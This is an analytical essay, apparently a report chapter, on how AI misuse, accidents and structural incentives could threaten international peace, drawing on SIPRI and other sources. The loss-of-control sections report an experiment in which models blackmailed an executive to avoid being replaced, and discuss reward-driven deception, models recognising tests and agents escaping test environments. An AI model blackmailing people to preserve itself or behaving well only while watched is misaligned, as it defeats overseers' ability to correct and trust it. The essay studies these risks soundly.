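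Two exit polls wrongly put Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead, and the contrast with the official count may have made the clip look more powerful than it was. Pollsters interviewed voters after the clip had spread, so any effect it had was already in their answers. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, in *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024), argue that attention to the recording distracted people from older reasons for Slovakia's vulnerability, including widespread distrust and politicians who spread pro-Russian disinformation. Nobody has firmly established who made the clip, or whether Russia was directly involved.

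The extortion campaign did more measurable damage. Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 that criminals had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal personal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The agent chose which data to steal, worked out how much money to demand and wrote the threatening notes. Almost everything the public knows about the case comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in seeming vigilant and perhaps also in making its product seem formidable. Still, a company gains little by inventing a story in which its own safeguards failed.

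### What AI adds

People have long used ordinary products for violence. SIPRI mentions machetes and cars, and recalls that in 2015 US officials wanted to know how ISIS had acquired so many Toyota pick-up trucks. SIPRI argues that AI differs from a pick-up truck because it lowers the skill attackers need, lets them work at a larger scale and may create new ways to do harm.

The evidence that AI reduces the skill attackers need is strongest for computer crime. The Anthropic report on the extortion campaign also described someone who sold ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and who apparently could not have written it without Claude. Some attacks no longer need any programming. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in ordinary English in a web page or email, and an AI assistant that reads them may obey and leak its owner's private information.

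The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025. The companies' tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is a good reason for caution, but it is much weaker evidence than a demonstration that the models do give such help.

Specialists in biological weapons have long argued that lack of information is only one of the barriers to making them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), found that even well-funded state programmes struggled, because much of the necessary knowledge is practical skill that scientists acquire by working together, and because poor management wasted the programmes' resources. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists. It killed people on the Tokyo underground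 with a nerve agent in 1995, but its attempts at biological weapons failed.

Anderljung and Hazell make a similar point about chemical weapons. A toxin design is dangerous only if someone can also produce and distribute the toxin, so export controls focus on the chemicals rather than on information about them. This objection gets weaker as models improve at things books cannot do, such as working out why an experiment failed, but it still holds in part because a model cannot supply the materials or the laboratory.

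The best evidence is about scale. In 2023, when Anderljung and Hazell wrote their paper, OpenAI charged $0.002 for 750 words of text. At that price, a million personal messages of 150 words each cost about $400. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against roughly thirty organisations, and estimated that the model had done 80 to 90% of the work. The group succeeded in only a few cases, partly because Claude sometimes reported made-up findings.

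Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that AI is being used in real cyberattacks. This evidence includes security analyses by AI companies, which indicate that attackers, some of them linked to states, use AI to assist their operations. But a company mostly sees the attacks that pass through its own service, so these analyses give little idea of how common such attacks are overall.

AI also lets defenders work at a larger scale, since they can use it to find the same flaws an intruder would look for and then repair them. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a project to use its new Mythos model for defensive security. Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how quickly organisations install repairs.

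Bengio and colleagues report experiments suggesting that AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing, so AI helps propagandists mainly by lowering their costs. But propagandists still have to reach people, and on social media that takes accounts that look genuine. Anderljung and Hazell suggest making such accounts harder to get by checking identities or charging a small fee. The Slovak case relied on a single well-timed recording rather than a large volume of content.

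The claim about new kinds of harm is the least supported. SIPRI's example is the drug-discovery program that suggested toxic molecules, but nobody made a weapon from them, and poisoners already had plenty of known poisons. Extortion is an old kind of crime, even when software sets the ransom. Prompt injection is a better example of a new harm, because it could not exist before people gave AI assistants access to their private files.

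Amodei's argument about surveillance suggests that a change in scale may amount to a new kind of harm. Police forces have always been able to follow a few people closely, but no state could afford to have someone read every citizen's messages closely. If AI makes that affordable, it could keep a repressive government in power for longer.

### From a crime to an international crisis

Most of these harms are matters for the police or an electoral commission. They threaten international peace only if further events follow, and those events differ from case to case.

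A false recording can affect other countries by changing who governs, even if nobody retaliates. Fico became prime minister in October 2023 and soon stopped sending Ukraine weapons from Slovak army stocks. If the recording helped him win, it affected the war in neighbouring Ukraine, but the evidence that it changed the result is thin.

A cyberattack usually begins to threaten international peace when the victim blames another state. In July 2022, hackers disrupted the Albanian government's online services. Albania blamed Iran and broke off diplomatic relations in September, and a second wave of attacks followed. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA judged that Iran had probably launched the second wave in retaliation for the public accusation and the break in relations. AI played no known part in these events, but they show how a cyberattack can lead to a dispute between governments.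 The dispute stopped well short of war, as most disputes over cyberattacks have so far.

AI could make investigators more likely to misidentify who carried out an attack. They have often treated sophistication as a clue, on the theory that only a state could have organised a complicated attack. If a small gang with an AI agent can do the same work, sophistication becomes a much weaker clue, and a government may accuse a rival state of something that criminals did. It could also blame criminals for a state's attack, since a state can hide more easily when more criminals are capable of such attacks.

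Public pressure makes either mistake more dangerous. SIPRI warns that after a paralysing cyberattack, the public may blame a particular state and political debate may turn to calls for action against it. A convincing fake recording of a foreign general ordering the attack would make those calls harder to resist. Such fakes do not always work. In March 2022, a fake video seemed to show Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender, but it was crude and he refuted it almost at once. However, he already had the world's attention and could reach his soldiers directly. An official trying to convince a rival country that an incriminating recording was fake would have much more trouble being believed.

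AI companies can sometimes help investigators attribute attacks correctly. Anthropic discovered the extortion campaign and the suspected Chinese espionage because the attackers used its service and left traces on its systems. An attacker who downloads an open model and runs it on a private computer leaves no such traces with the developer.

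## Accidental risk: failures and side effects

SIPRI puts two kinds of harm under accidental risk. A system can fail to perform as its developers intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. It can also work well and still do harm as a side effect, as the combustion engine did. Zwetsloot and Dafoe counted only the failures as accidents, so SIPRI in effect moved side effects from the structural category to the accidental one.

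Failures and side effects need different precautions. Engineers can look for failures by testing a system, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention that this work aims to make systems interpretable, so that people can see how they reach a result, and robust, so that they do not fail catastrophically. These measures do little to prevent side effects, because a system can pass every test and cause harm only once millions of people use it.

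Whether a harm is a failure or a side effect depends on what one takes the system's purpose to be. For example, social media companies use recommender algorithms to choose which posts each user sees. If political hostility holds people's attention, a more hostile public is a side effect of an algorithm meant to hold attention, but a failure of one meant to show people what they would value on reflection.

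### Recommender algorithms

SIPRI uses these algorithms as its digital example of a side effect. It states as fact that they create echo chambers and filter bubbles, in which people mostly meet opinions they already share, and that this worsens political polarisation. But the source it cites, a 2022 literature review by Amy Ross Arguedas and colleagues at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, found that echo chambers are much less common than people assume. The review found no support for the idea of filter bubbles, and mixed evidence on polarisation.

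Experiments have not settled whether feed algorithms increase political hostility. In a study published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their hostility towards the other party did not measurably change. Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in the research. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had temporarily adjusted its algorithm during the study to suppress misinformation, so the comparison may understate the algorithm's normal effect.

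Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, found that changing people's feeds can shift their political attitudes. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported on a browser extension that moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in users' feeds. After ten days, users' feelings about the other party had improved by about two points on a 100-point scale if the extension moved these posts down, and worsened by about the same amount if it moved them up. In 2026 Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported that switching people from a chronological feed to X's algorithm for seven weeks made their political opinions more conservative, including on the war in Ukraine, but did not significantly change their hostility towards the other party. Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect, apparently because people kept following the accounts it had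 led them to.

So ranking can change attitudes, though the effects are modest and depend on what the algorithm promotes. SIPRI's claim is about the polarisation of whole societies over years, which an experiment that changes a few thousand feeds for a few weeks cannot measure. For example, politicians and journalists may adapt to the algorithm by producing more of what it promotes, which would affect people in both the treatment and control groups. The claim may be right, but it is a poor standard example of a known side effect.

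Myanmar is the case with the clearest link to violence. UN investigators reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred of the Rohingya minority, and Amnesty International later argued that its algorithms had amplified the hatred. Even there, the algorithms were only part of the cause, because military officers deliberately posted much of the material.

### Normal accidents

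SIPRI cites Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) for the idea of unintended effects in general, but Perrow's theory is narrower. He used two properties to explain why some technologies have disasters that nobody seems able to prevent.

Perrow expected serious accidents in systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, there is little slack between one step and the next, so trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a department gets its timetable wrong, people have weeks to fix it. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they happen often.

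His main case was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The pumps that supplied cooling water stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left their valves closed. A relief valve then opened, as it should have, but stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that it had shut, because the light showed only the command to close. The operators saw signs of too much water in the system and mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling.

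Investigators judged that the operators had turned a minor fault into a serious accident. Perrow replied that they had acted reasonably on what their instruments showed, and that their error became obvious only in hindsight. Blaming them would achieve little, since the next crew would face the same misleading light. Adding safety devices does not always help either, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear power because he thought the risk was too great and the benefits could be obtained in other ways.

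Perrow's theory fits what SIPRI calls failures much better than what it calls side effects. The accidents Perrow describes begin with several small things going wrong at once, whereas the combustion engine had side effects even though it worked as intended.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this tradition of safety research to AI. They accept that operators usually act in good faith, and add that a system can fail even when every component meets its specification. A model's high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the hospital or newsroom using it is safe. But they reject the idea that disasters come mainly from interactions nobody could have foreseen. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the rubber seals were dangerous, but the organisation did not act on that knowledge. If Kroll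 and colleagues are right about most disasters, Perrow's argument is a reason to excuse the operators but not their managers.

A chatbot on a social network is complex in Perrow's sense because its answer depends on the model, the pages its search tool finds, other users' posts and the wording of the question. It is usually only loosely coupled to anything dangerous, because someone can correct a false answer before anyone acts on it. A military crisis leaves less time for such corrections. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, provided some of the slack in the system by deciding it was a false alarm.

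### From a chatbot's error to a crisis

SIPRI's main accidental scenario has four steps. Chatbots make factual errors, the errors make the information available to the public less reliable, people start to distrust what their governments tell them, and governments then find it harder to calm the public in a crisis. There is plenty of evidence for the first step but less for the later ones.

AI systems have made many errors during recent wars. In March 2025 X made its chatbot, Grok, free to all users, who could ask it about any post. When Israel and Iran went to war that June, people used it to check footage. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts on the conflict from four days. One AI-generated video of a ruined airport drew over 6.8 million views, and Grok answered 312 requests to check it. Before X's users attached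 a correction to the video, 31% of the answers treated it as real damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and some answers given within the same minute contradicted each other. Grok then began to cite the correction and its answers improved, although a few still treated the video as real. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that both Grok and the chatbot of the search company Perplexity wrongly confirmed a rumour that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran.

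On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. It killed 160 children and five staff, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). Some people on X claimed that the footage was old and that the strike had never happened. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that Grok placed the footage in Kabul in 2021, after an attack on a different school. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM found that Grok also placed it in Pakistan before correctly identifying it as recent footage from Iran. Such an error matters more than most because beliefs about who killed the children, or whether anyone did, can affect what a government's citizens and allies will support.

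Other tests give very different error rates. In April 2026 NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested the French chatbot Le Chat on ten falsehoods about the Iran war from Russian, Iranian and Chinese sources. The chatbot's error rate was 50% in English and 56.6% in French, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation*. Three months later NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR put 30 questions about state-backed falsehoods to six popular chatbots. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. They also left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results, but the AI summaries above search results did worse than the links beneath them.

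The products differ, and so do the questions they were asked. The Le Chat test included requests from an imaginary propagandist, which NPR's did not. NPR asked about text claims up to seven months old that NewsGuard had already refuted, while Grok's users asked about videos a few hours old.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about events that the BBC had reported the same day. The best four got over 90% right, so newness alone does not explain chatbots' errors. Accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average when the researchers removed the answer options, and models that had scored 88 to 96% dropped to between 19 and 70% when a question contained a subtle false premise. More than 70% of the errors came from failing to find the right source, and models that found it almost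 always answered correctly. That fits the airport video, where Grok improved as soon as there was a correction to cite. Chatbots seem to be least reliable when no trustworthy source has published an answer yet or when the question assumes something false, and both situations are common in the first hours of a crisis.

Chatbot errors can pollute the wider information environment if people believe and repeat them, and there is some evidence that people do. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes experiments with 705 Americans, who changed their judgement of a headline after a chatbot checked it even when the check was wrong or inconclusive. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) reports that people often took Grok's wrong answers about the Iran war as confirmation and passed them on. This pollution can lead to further errors because, according to research that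 NPR describes, AI tools make more errors on topics where dubious sources are common and reliable ones are rare.

But corrections accumulate too. By the ceasefire on 8 April, Grok had mentioned the Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages, though ASL19 runs Factnameh and so has an interest in this figure. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, counted 39 major chatbot errors in a five-month test and found that some models gave corrected answers days later, often citing its articles. Nobody seems to have measured whether the errors or the corrections are growing faster. Most of the falsehoods in these wars also began with people, many of whom spread them deliberately. The chatbots mainly repeated them, so the spread of false information is only partly accidental.

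The evidence for the third step, distrust of governments, is weak. In an experiment published in 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed people in Britain a fake video of Barack Obama. It deceived few of them but left many unsure, and the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. This is a relevant effect, but it concerns trust in news rather than in governments. Americans' trust in their federal government fell from about three-quarters in the early 1960s to about a fifth in the 2010s, before chatbots were widely used. Chatbots might add to the decline, but other causes are clearly enough to produce it. The experiment with headlines suggests a different danger, which is that people trust the chatbot too much.

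The last step is plausible but has hardly been tested. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, Indian television channels falsely reported that the Indian navy had attacked the port of Karachi, and Grok also made errors about the conflict. The two governments still agreed to a ceasefire after four days. One case proves little, and perhaps the falsehoods made the ceasefire harder to reach, but it shows that governments can sometimes end a crisis despite widespread false information.

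False information can also mislead officials directly, without any public distrust. In December 2016 an invented news story claimed that an Israeli minister had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry pointed out that the story was fictitious, and the matter ended there. Officials and their staff now also use chatbots, and one who asks about a rumour during a crisis could get a wrong answer. SIPRI's scenario leaves out this risk, which seems at least as worrying as the longer chain of events it describes.

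### Loss of control

SIPRI also classifies loss of control as an accidental risk, because it could be a side effect of developers succeeding in making AI more intelligent. A more intelligent system might be able to evade the people in charge of it. This would matter for peace because the harm could be global, for instance if an AI system used its control of critical infrastructure to blackmail officials into leaving it switched on.

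In the early days of the field, Alan Turing considered the possibility that machines might outsmart people, but until recently few researchers thought this was a realistic danger. Several prominent researchers now do, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from Google DeepMind, explains how it might happen. Developers cannot specify exactly what they want, so training will sometimes reward the wrong behaviour. For instance, a programming system might be rewarded for all the code its reviewers approve, including code with hidden faults. The system might then learn to pursue approval instead of good code, and carry that goal into new situations. If it can also plan ahead, it may behave well only while people are checking.

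The researchers rate each part of this scenario separately. They consider planning very likely to develop as models improve, and faulty rewards very common. They are least sure whether training would produce harmful long-term goals, rating this anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, because nobody had seen it happen when they wrote in 2025. Much of the disagreement about loss of control concerns this last question.

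SIPRI reports that many people in the AI community find the scenario highly implausible and think it distracts from more urgent problems. Kroll and colleagues object to treating AI as a disaster in itself because they think risk arises from how components, people and organisations interact in a particular setting. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people confuse intelligence with power. They say an AI system can do only what its surroundings allow, which companies and governments can restrict with ordinary measures such as audits and limits on access. This is a good reply to the idea that intelligence alone would be enough, but it is less reassuring if companies choose to give agents more access because that makes them more useful.

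In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested 16 models from several companies in a fictional office. Each model learned from emails that an executive was going to replace it and was also having an affair. Models from every company blackmailed the executive in at least some runs, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of its runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. The experiment shows that models could resort to blackmail, but not how often they would do so in ordinary work.

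The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision. It also noted that models more often recognised when they were being tested, which makes good test results less reliable. Later in the year, AI agents did get out of test environments. Loss of control involves getting past a barrier, as these agents did, and then staying out of control once people try to intervene. The evidence for the second part is still mostly experimental. The risk has therefore moved some way from speculative towards known on SIPRI's scale, but it is not yet a known risk.

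### Mistakes and misalignment

Google DeepMind divides most of what others call accidents into two categories, mistakes and misalignment. In a mistake, the AI system causes harm without knowing that it will, while in misalignment it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.

The paper says a system causes harm "knowingly" if the reason for the harm lies inside the system and its training rather than outside in the world. The system doesn't have to be conscious. If an AI system jokes about death to someone at a funeral without having been told about the funeral, the reason lies outside and the joke is a mistake. But when a lending program turns down applicants because they belong to a minority, the reason lies inside, and the paper counts this as misalignment even if the program could never state the reason in words.

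Chatbots' errors about wars include both kinds. When Grok placed the Minab footage in Kabul, it probably lacked reliable information about the video, so this was most likely a mistake. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) tested for the other kind by running nine configurations of models from four companies through 90 conversations each about real conflicts. Failures included answers that were likely to mislead decision-makers or that presented the denial of a genocide as a valid opinion. The failure rates ranged from 6% to 47%. When the simulated user pressed for "balance" about atrocities whose facts were well established, five of the nine configurations failed 80 to 100% of the time.

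In one conversation, a user asked Grok 4 to revise a summary of the Srebrenica massacre, which international courts have ruled a genocide. Grok removed the word "genocide" from the title and presented the ruling as one perspective among others. Lack of information is a poor explanation, since the verdict is easy to find. Kryshtal suggests that the model may have learned in training to please its users, but says that the link still needs checking. Google DeepMind lists that tendency as a form of misalignment.

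Distinguishing mistakes from misalignment is useful because the remedies differ. Mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so better models and better sources should reduce them. Where the stakes are too high to wait for these improvements, developers can keep AI out of the situation, release it in stages, or have a separate system check each action before it takes effect. Misalignment may not decrease as models improve. A more capable model whose goal is to please its user could become better at doing so, and one with a harmful goal would be more dangerous.

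Google DeepMind thinks severe harm from mistakes is much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering and defences against adversaries should prevent most of it. It makes exceptions for AI that inadvertently invents dangerous technology and for military uses, where competition might lead to careless deployment. This reasoning works for power stations but less well for the information supply, where there is no safety engineer and the harm comes from many small errors, none of which would count as severe.

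Whether misalignment counts as an accident depends on whose intentions matter. Under SIPRI's definition, which considers only people's intentions, a system that deceives its developers has caused an accident, because no person wanted it to. But a bank manager would not call a robbery by a cashier an accident merely because the bank never intended it. An AI system has no legal responsibility and may have nothing like a cashier's motives, but the comparison is close enough for deciding on precautions. A bank protects itself from dishonest staff with separate checks and limited access, not just better training, and Google DeepMind recommends much the same for models that might be misaligned. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives misalignment its own category and lists accidents as a risk amplifier.

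### Does "accident" excuse anyone?

The AI researcher David Krueger dislikes the word "accident" for a different reason. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, he argued that it makes a catastrophe sound unpredictable when the risk was painfully obvious and people did not take it seriously enough. In his view, developers should have known better, some of them almost certainly did, and their good intentions are no excuse. He also rejects "misuse", because it suggests that a villain wanted the catastrophe. Krueger expects fairly ordinary people to accept some danger to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He later explained that he objected mainly to using the two terms as a pair, because neither covers this kind of behavior.

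John Wentworth, another researcher, replied that he hears the word "accident" in almost the opposite way, because in industry an accident is typically a painfully obvious risk that nobody dealt with. Rohin Shah made a similar point, replying that people called the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blamed Boeing. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that blaming a company leads people to think that developers just need to be more careful, when the pressure to be careless would remain.

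Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, gave the fullest answer. He argued that people can be to blame for accidents. The official inquiry into Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame, and a driver who shuts his eyes on a dare and crashes through the front door of an IKEA has also had an accident. Byrnes had a practical reason to keep "accident" or a similar word, too. When he tells newcomers that AI might kill everyone, they tend to assume that someone would order it to, and he needs a way to say that nobody would want it to happen. But he agreed that accident and misuse do not cover everything. If two countries fought a war with advanced AI and humanity died in the crossfire, he would call it neither.

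The disagreement is partly about what the word "accident" suggests, and ordinary usage offers support for both sides. Some road safety specialists avoid the word for Krueger's reason, while aviation investigators use it without excusing anybody. The more important question is whether one category should include both harms that nobody could have foreseen and harms that people foresaw and accepted.

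Criminal lawyers use a finer scale of responsibility, and Krueger's essay includes a slide showing a version of it. Suppose a company's chatbot for checking war footage reports during a crisis that a fake video of a missile strike is real, and an angry crowd burns down an embassy. On this scale, the company's responsibility depends on what its managers wanted and knew.

| State of mind | What was true of the managers |
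|---|---|
| Intent | They wanted the chatbot to confirm the fake, in order to provoke the attack |
| Known side effect | They did not want an attack, but were practically certain that one would follow |
| Recklessness | They knew of a serious risk and released the chatbot anyway, without a good enough reason |
| Negligence | They never thought about the risk, although a reasonable company would have |
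| Pure accident | They took reasonable care and could not have been expected to foresee it |

Under SIPRI's definitions, every row but the first is an accidental risk, because the harm was unintended. This supports Krueger's complaint, since it puts managers who were nearly certain of the attack in the same category as managers who could not have foreseen it. But it also supports Byrnes, because "accidental" describes how the harm came about, not who is to blame, so a regulator who uses SIPRI's framework needs to consider blame separately. Penalties for a known side effect or recklessness might change what the managers do next time, but they would achieve little after a pure accident, when the money would be better spent on research into what went wrong.

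The scale is harder to apply to organisations than to individuals, because knowledge is often spread among people who do not talk to each other. At NASA, some engineers knew about the seals, but the people who approved the launch may not have understood the danger. Whether NASA was reckless or negligent depends on whether one considers what its staff knew or only what its decision-makers knew. A company could benefit from keeping its managers ignorant, unless the law expects them to find out.

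A company's place on the scale can also change while its product stays the same. Before 2025, a company might reasonably have failed to foresee that people would use a general chatbot to check footage during a war. After DFRLab published its figures in June 2025, it became much harder for companies offering such chatbots to call the next false confirmation a pure accident.

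## Structural risk: how AI changes incentives and the balance of power

### Less secure nuclear forces

Countries with nuclear weapons deter each other by making sure that an enemy cannot destroy all of their weapons at once. They put missiles on submarines, move them around on trucks or bury them in hardened silos. An attacker who expects enough of these missiles to survive also expects retaliation, and so has little reason to attack. The weapons that would survive an attack are called a second-strike force.

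AI could make these forces easier to find, because software can search satellite images and other sensor data much faster than human analysts can. This software could come from civilian work. For example, a method that recognises lorries in photographs for a logistics company may also recognise missile launchers.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain how this could lead to war. Suppose one country learns to track its rival's launchers. In a crisis, the rival fears losing its weapons to a surprise attack, so it has a reason to escalate while it still has them. The first country can anticipate this, which gives it a reason to strike even earlier. Neither government wanted a war, and AI need not play any part in the fighting. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, points out that deterrence could collapse even if the rival only suspected that the first country could find its launchers.

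The main objection is that a disarming strike has to be almost perfect. For example, if a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Even at 99% per launcher, it is only about 37%. If the country has only ten launchers, a 95% chance per launcher gives the attacker about a 60% chance of destroying them all, so better tracking should worry countries with small arsenals most. The calculation assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others', which would be wrong if an attacker could disable the command system they all depend on.

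Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that it remained to be seen how plausible the scenario was, and the evidence is still indirect. China has built hundreds of missile silos since about 2020, and many analysts think China doubted whether its smaller arsenal would survive an attack. But American missile defences and precise conventional weapons could explain that doubt without AI. AI may also help countries hide their launchers, for example by planning routes that avoid satellites.

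### Intrusions that look like attacks

A government that wants to know what cyberattacks a rival is preparing has to look inside the rival's networks. It usually has to break in long before a crisis, because finding a way in takes time. But the same access can often be used to copy files or delete them, so a rival that discovers the intrusion cannot tell whether to expect spying or sabotage. It may assume the worst and break into more networks in response. The political scientist Ben Buchanan called this the cybersecurity dilemma. It is a form of the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps make another less secure and provoke a response that leaves both worse off.

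AI could make the dilemma worse by making intrusions cheaper and therefore more common. In 2019, according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, many analysts feared that AI would help attackers more than defenders, but it is still uncertain whether it will.

The speed of AI attacks may matter more than whether AI favours attackers or defenders. If an AI agent can break into a system and cause damage within minutes, defenders cannot wait for an official to approve each response, so they have a reason to automate their defences. Kilian reports that damaging intrusions have already pushed governments to do this. He also notes that malicious software tends to spread beyond its intended targets. In 2017, the NotPetya program spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. An automated defence could treat such accidental spread as a deliberate attack.

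So far, states have mostly answered cyberattacks with accusations, sanctions and expulsions of diplomats. This is reassuring, but in nearly all these cases people had days or weeks to decide what to do.

### Speed over safety

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that, according to later investigations, the car detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

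The case shows how competition can affect a decision about safety. But it is a poor example of a risk that no single person could have changed, because one stubborn manager might have kept the brake on.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers, as organisations, are prone to drift towards failure however capable their systems become. The title borrows a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied how NASA came to accept departures from its own safety standards because nothing terrible had happened yet. The paper compares AI developers with the organisations behind the Challenger explosion, the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. All three cases ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often organisations under similar pressure avoid disaster.

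A simple game with invented numbers shows why careful developers might still race. Two developers each decide whether to build a new model carefully or fast. If they make the same choice, they split a prize of 100 evenly. If only one goes fast, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If there is a disaster, each loses 100, whoever caused it. The probability of a disaster is 2% if neither goes fast, 10% if one does and 20% if both do.

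Each developer's expected payoff is its share of the prize minus its expected loss from a disaster. Two careful developers get 50 − 2 = 48 each. If only one developer is fast, it gets 80 − 10 = 70 and its careful rival gets 20 − 10 = 10. Two fast developers get 50 − 20 = 30 each.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 48, B gets 48 | A gets 10, B gets 70 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 70, B gets 10 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

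A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by going fast whatever B does. It gets 70 instead of 48 if B is careful, and 30 instead of 10 if B goes fast. B has the same incentive, so both go fast and get 30 each. If both had been careful, they would have got 48 each with a tenth of the danger.

If a regulator imposes a fine of 25 on any developer that goes fast, going fast yields 45 against a careful rival and 5 against a fast one, compared with 48 and 10 for being careful. Being careful is then better whatever the other developer does, so nobody pays the fine. Any fine above 22 would work if the regulator always enforced it. If the regulator caught only half of the offenders, a fine of 25 would average 12.5, and both developers would go fast again.

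The outcome also depends on the other numbers. If each developer expected to lose 400 instead of 100 in a disaster, both would be careful without a fine. They would also be careful if customers valued safety enough that a lone fast developer won only 55 of the prize. Racing is therefore most likely where being first is very valuable and developers would bear, or think they would bear, little of the loss from a disaster.

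The model leaves out the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, so it understates the case for intervening. It has only two developers, who agree about the dangers and choose once, without talking to each other. If they chose repeatedly and could see each other's choices, each might stay careful as long as the other did. Going fast would gain a developer 22 once and lose it 18 in every later round, so with these numbers the arrangement could hold if the chance of another round was always at least 55%. The arrangement becomes more fragile with more developers, because newcomers have made no promises and any of them can restart the race.

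Governments can also play such a game, and they have no regulator above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought that the United States would hand lethal decisions to machines only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed". If every government followed that rule, none would go first, but a government that wrongly believed a rival had done so could hand over its own decisions and lead the others to follow.

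### Jobs and national power

The first of SIPRI's four structural scenarios concerns the distribution of power within and between countries. Within countries, automation and the relocation of production could cause unemployment and then unrest.

Some evidence suggests that job losses change politics. A 2020 study by David Autor and colleagues found that American districts more exposed to Chinese imports became more politically polarised and shifted to the right. They called their evidence strong but not definitive. Imports differ from AI, but they removed many jobs from particular places in a short time, as AI could.

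The link from politics to war is much weaker. In the early 1930s about a quarter of American workers were unemployed, and the share in Germany was at least as high. American voters chose Franklin Roosevelt, while in Germany the crisis helped bring Hitler to power. The effect of mass unemployment on peace seems to depend heavily on a country's institutions and history.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which also questions loss of control, predicts that the economic effects of AI will take decades because of regulation, habits and the way organisations work. Slow change would give governments time to help workers who lose their jobs. SIPRI also reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and others expected AI progress itself to slow. That objection looks weaker now because models have kept improving quickly.

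The countries best placed to use advanced AI could speed up their science and modernise their armed forces. A country that expects to fall far behind might prefer a confrontation now to a weaker position later, which is how Copeland explains Germany's decisions in 1914.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare the destabilising power of advanced AI to that of nuclear weapons in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project, through cyberattacks or even by bombing data centres, rather than let the rival achieve dominance. If so, a civilian data centre could become a military target. SIPRI calls the comparison with nuclear weapons highly debated. The scenario also requires governments to believe that a lead in AI would be decisive and lasting. A government that expected to catch up within months would have little reason to attack.

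### Dependence on AI

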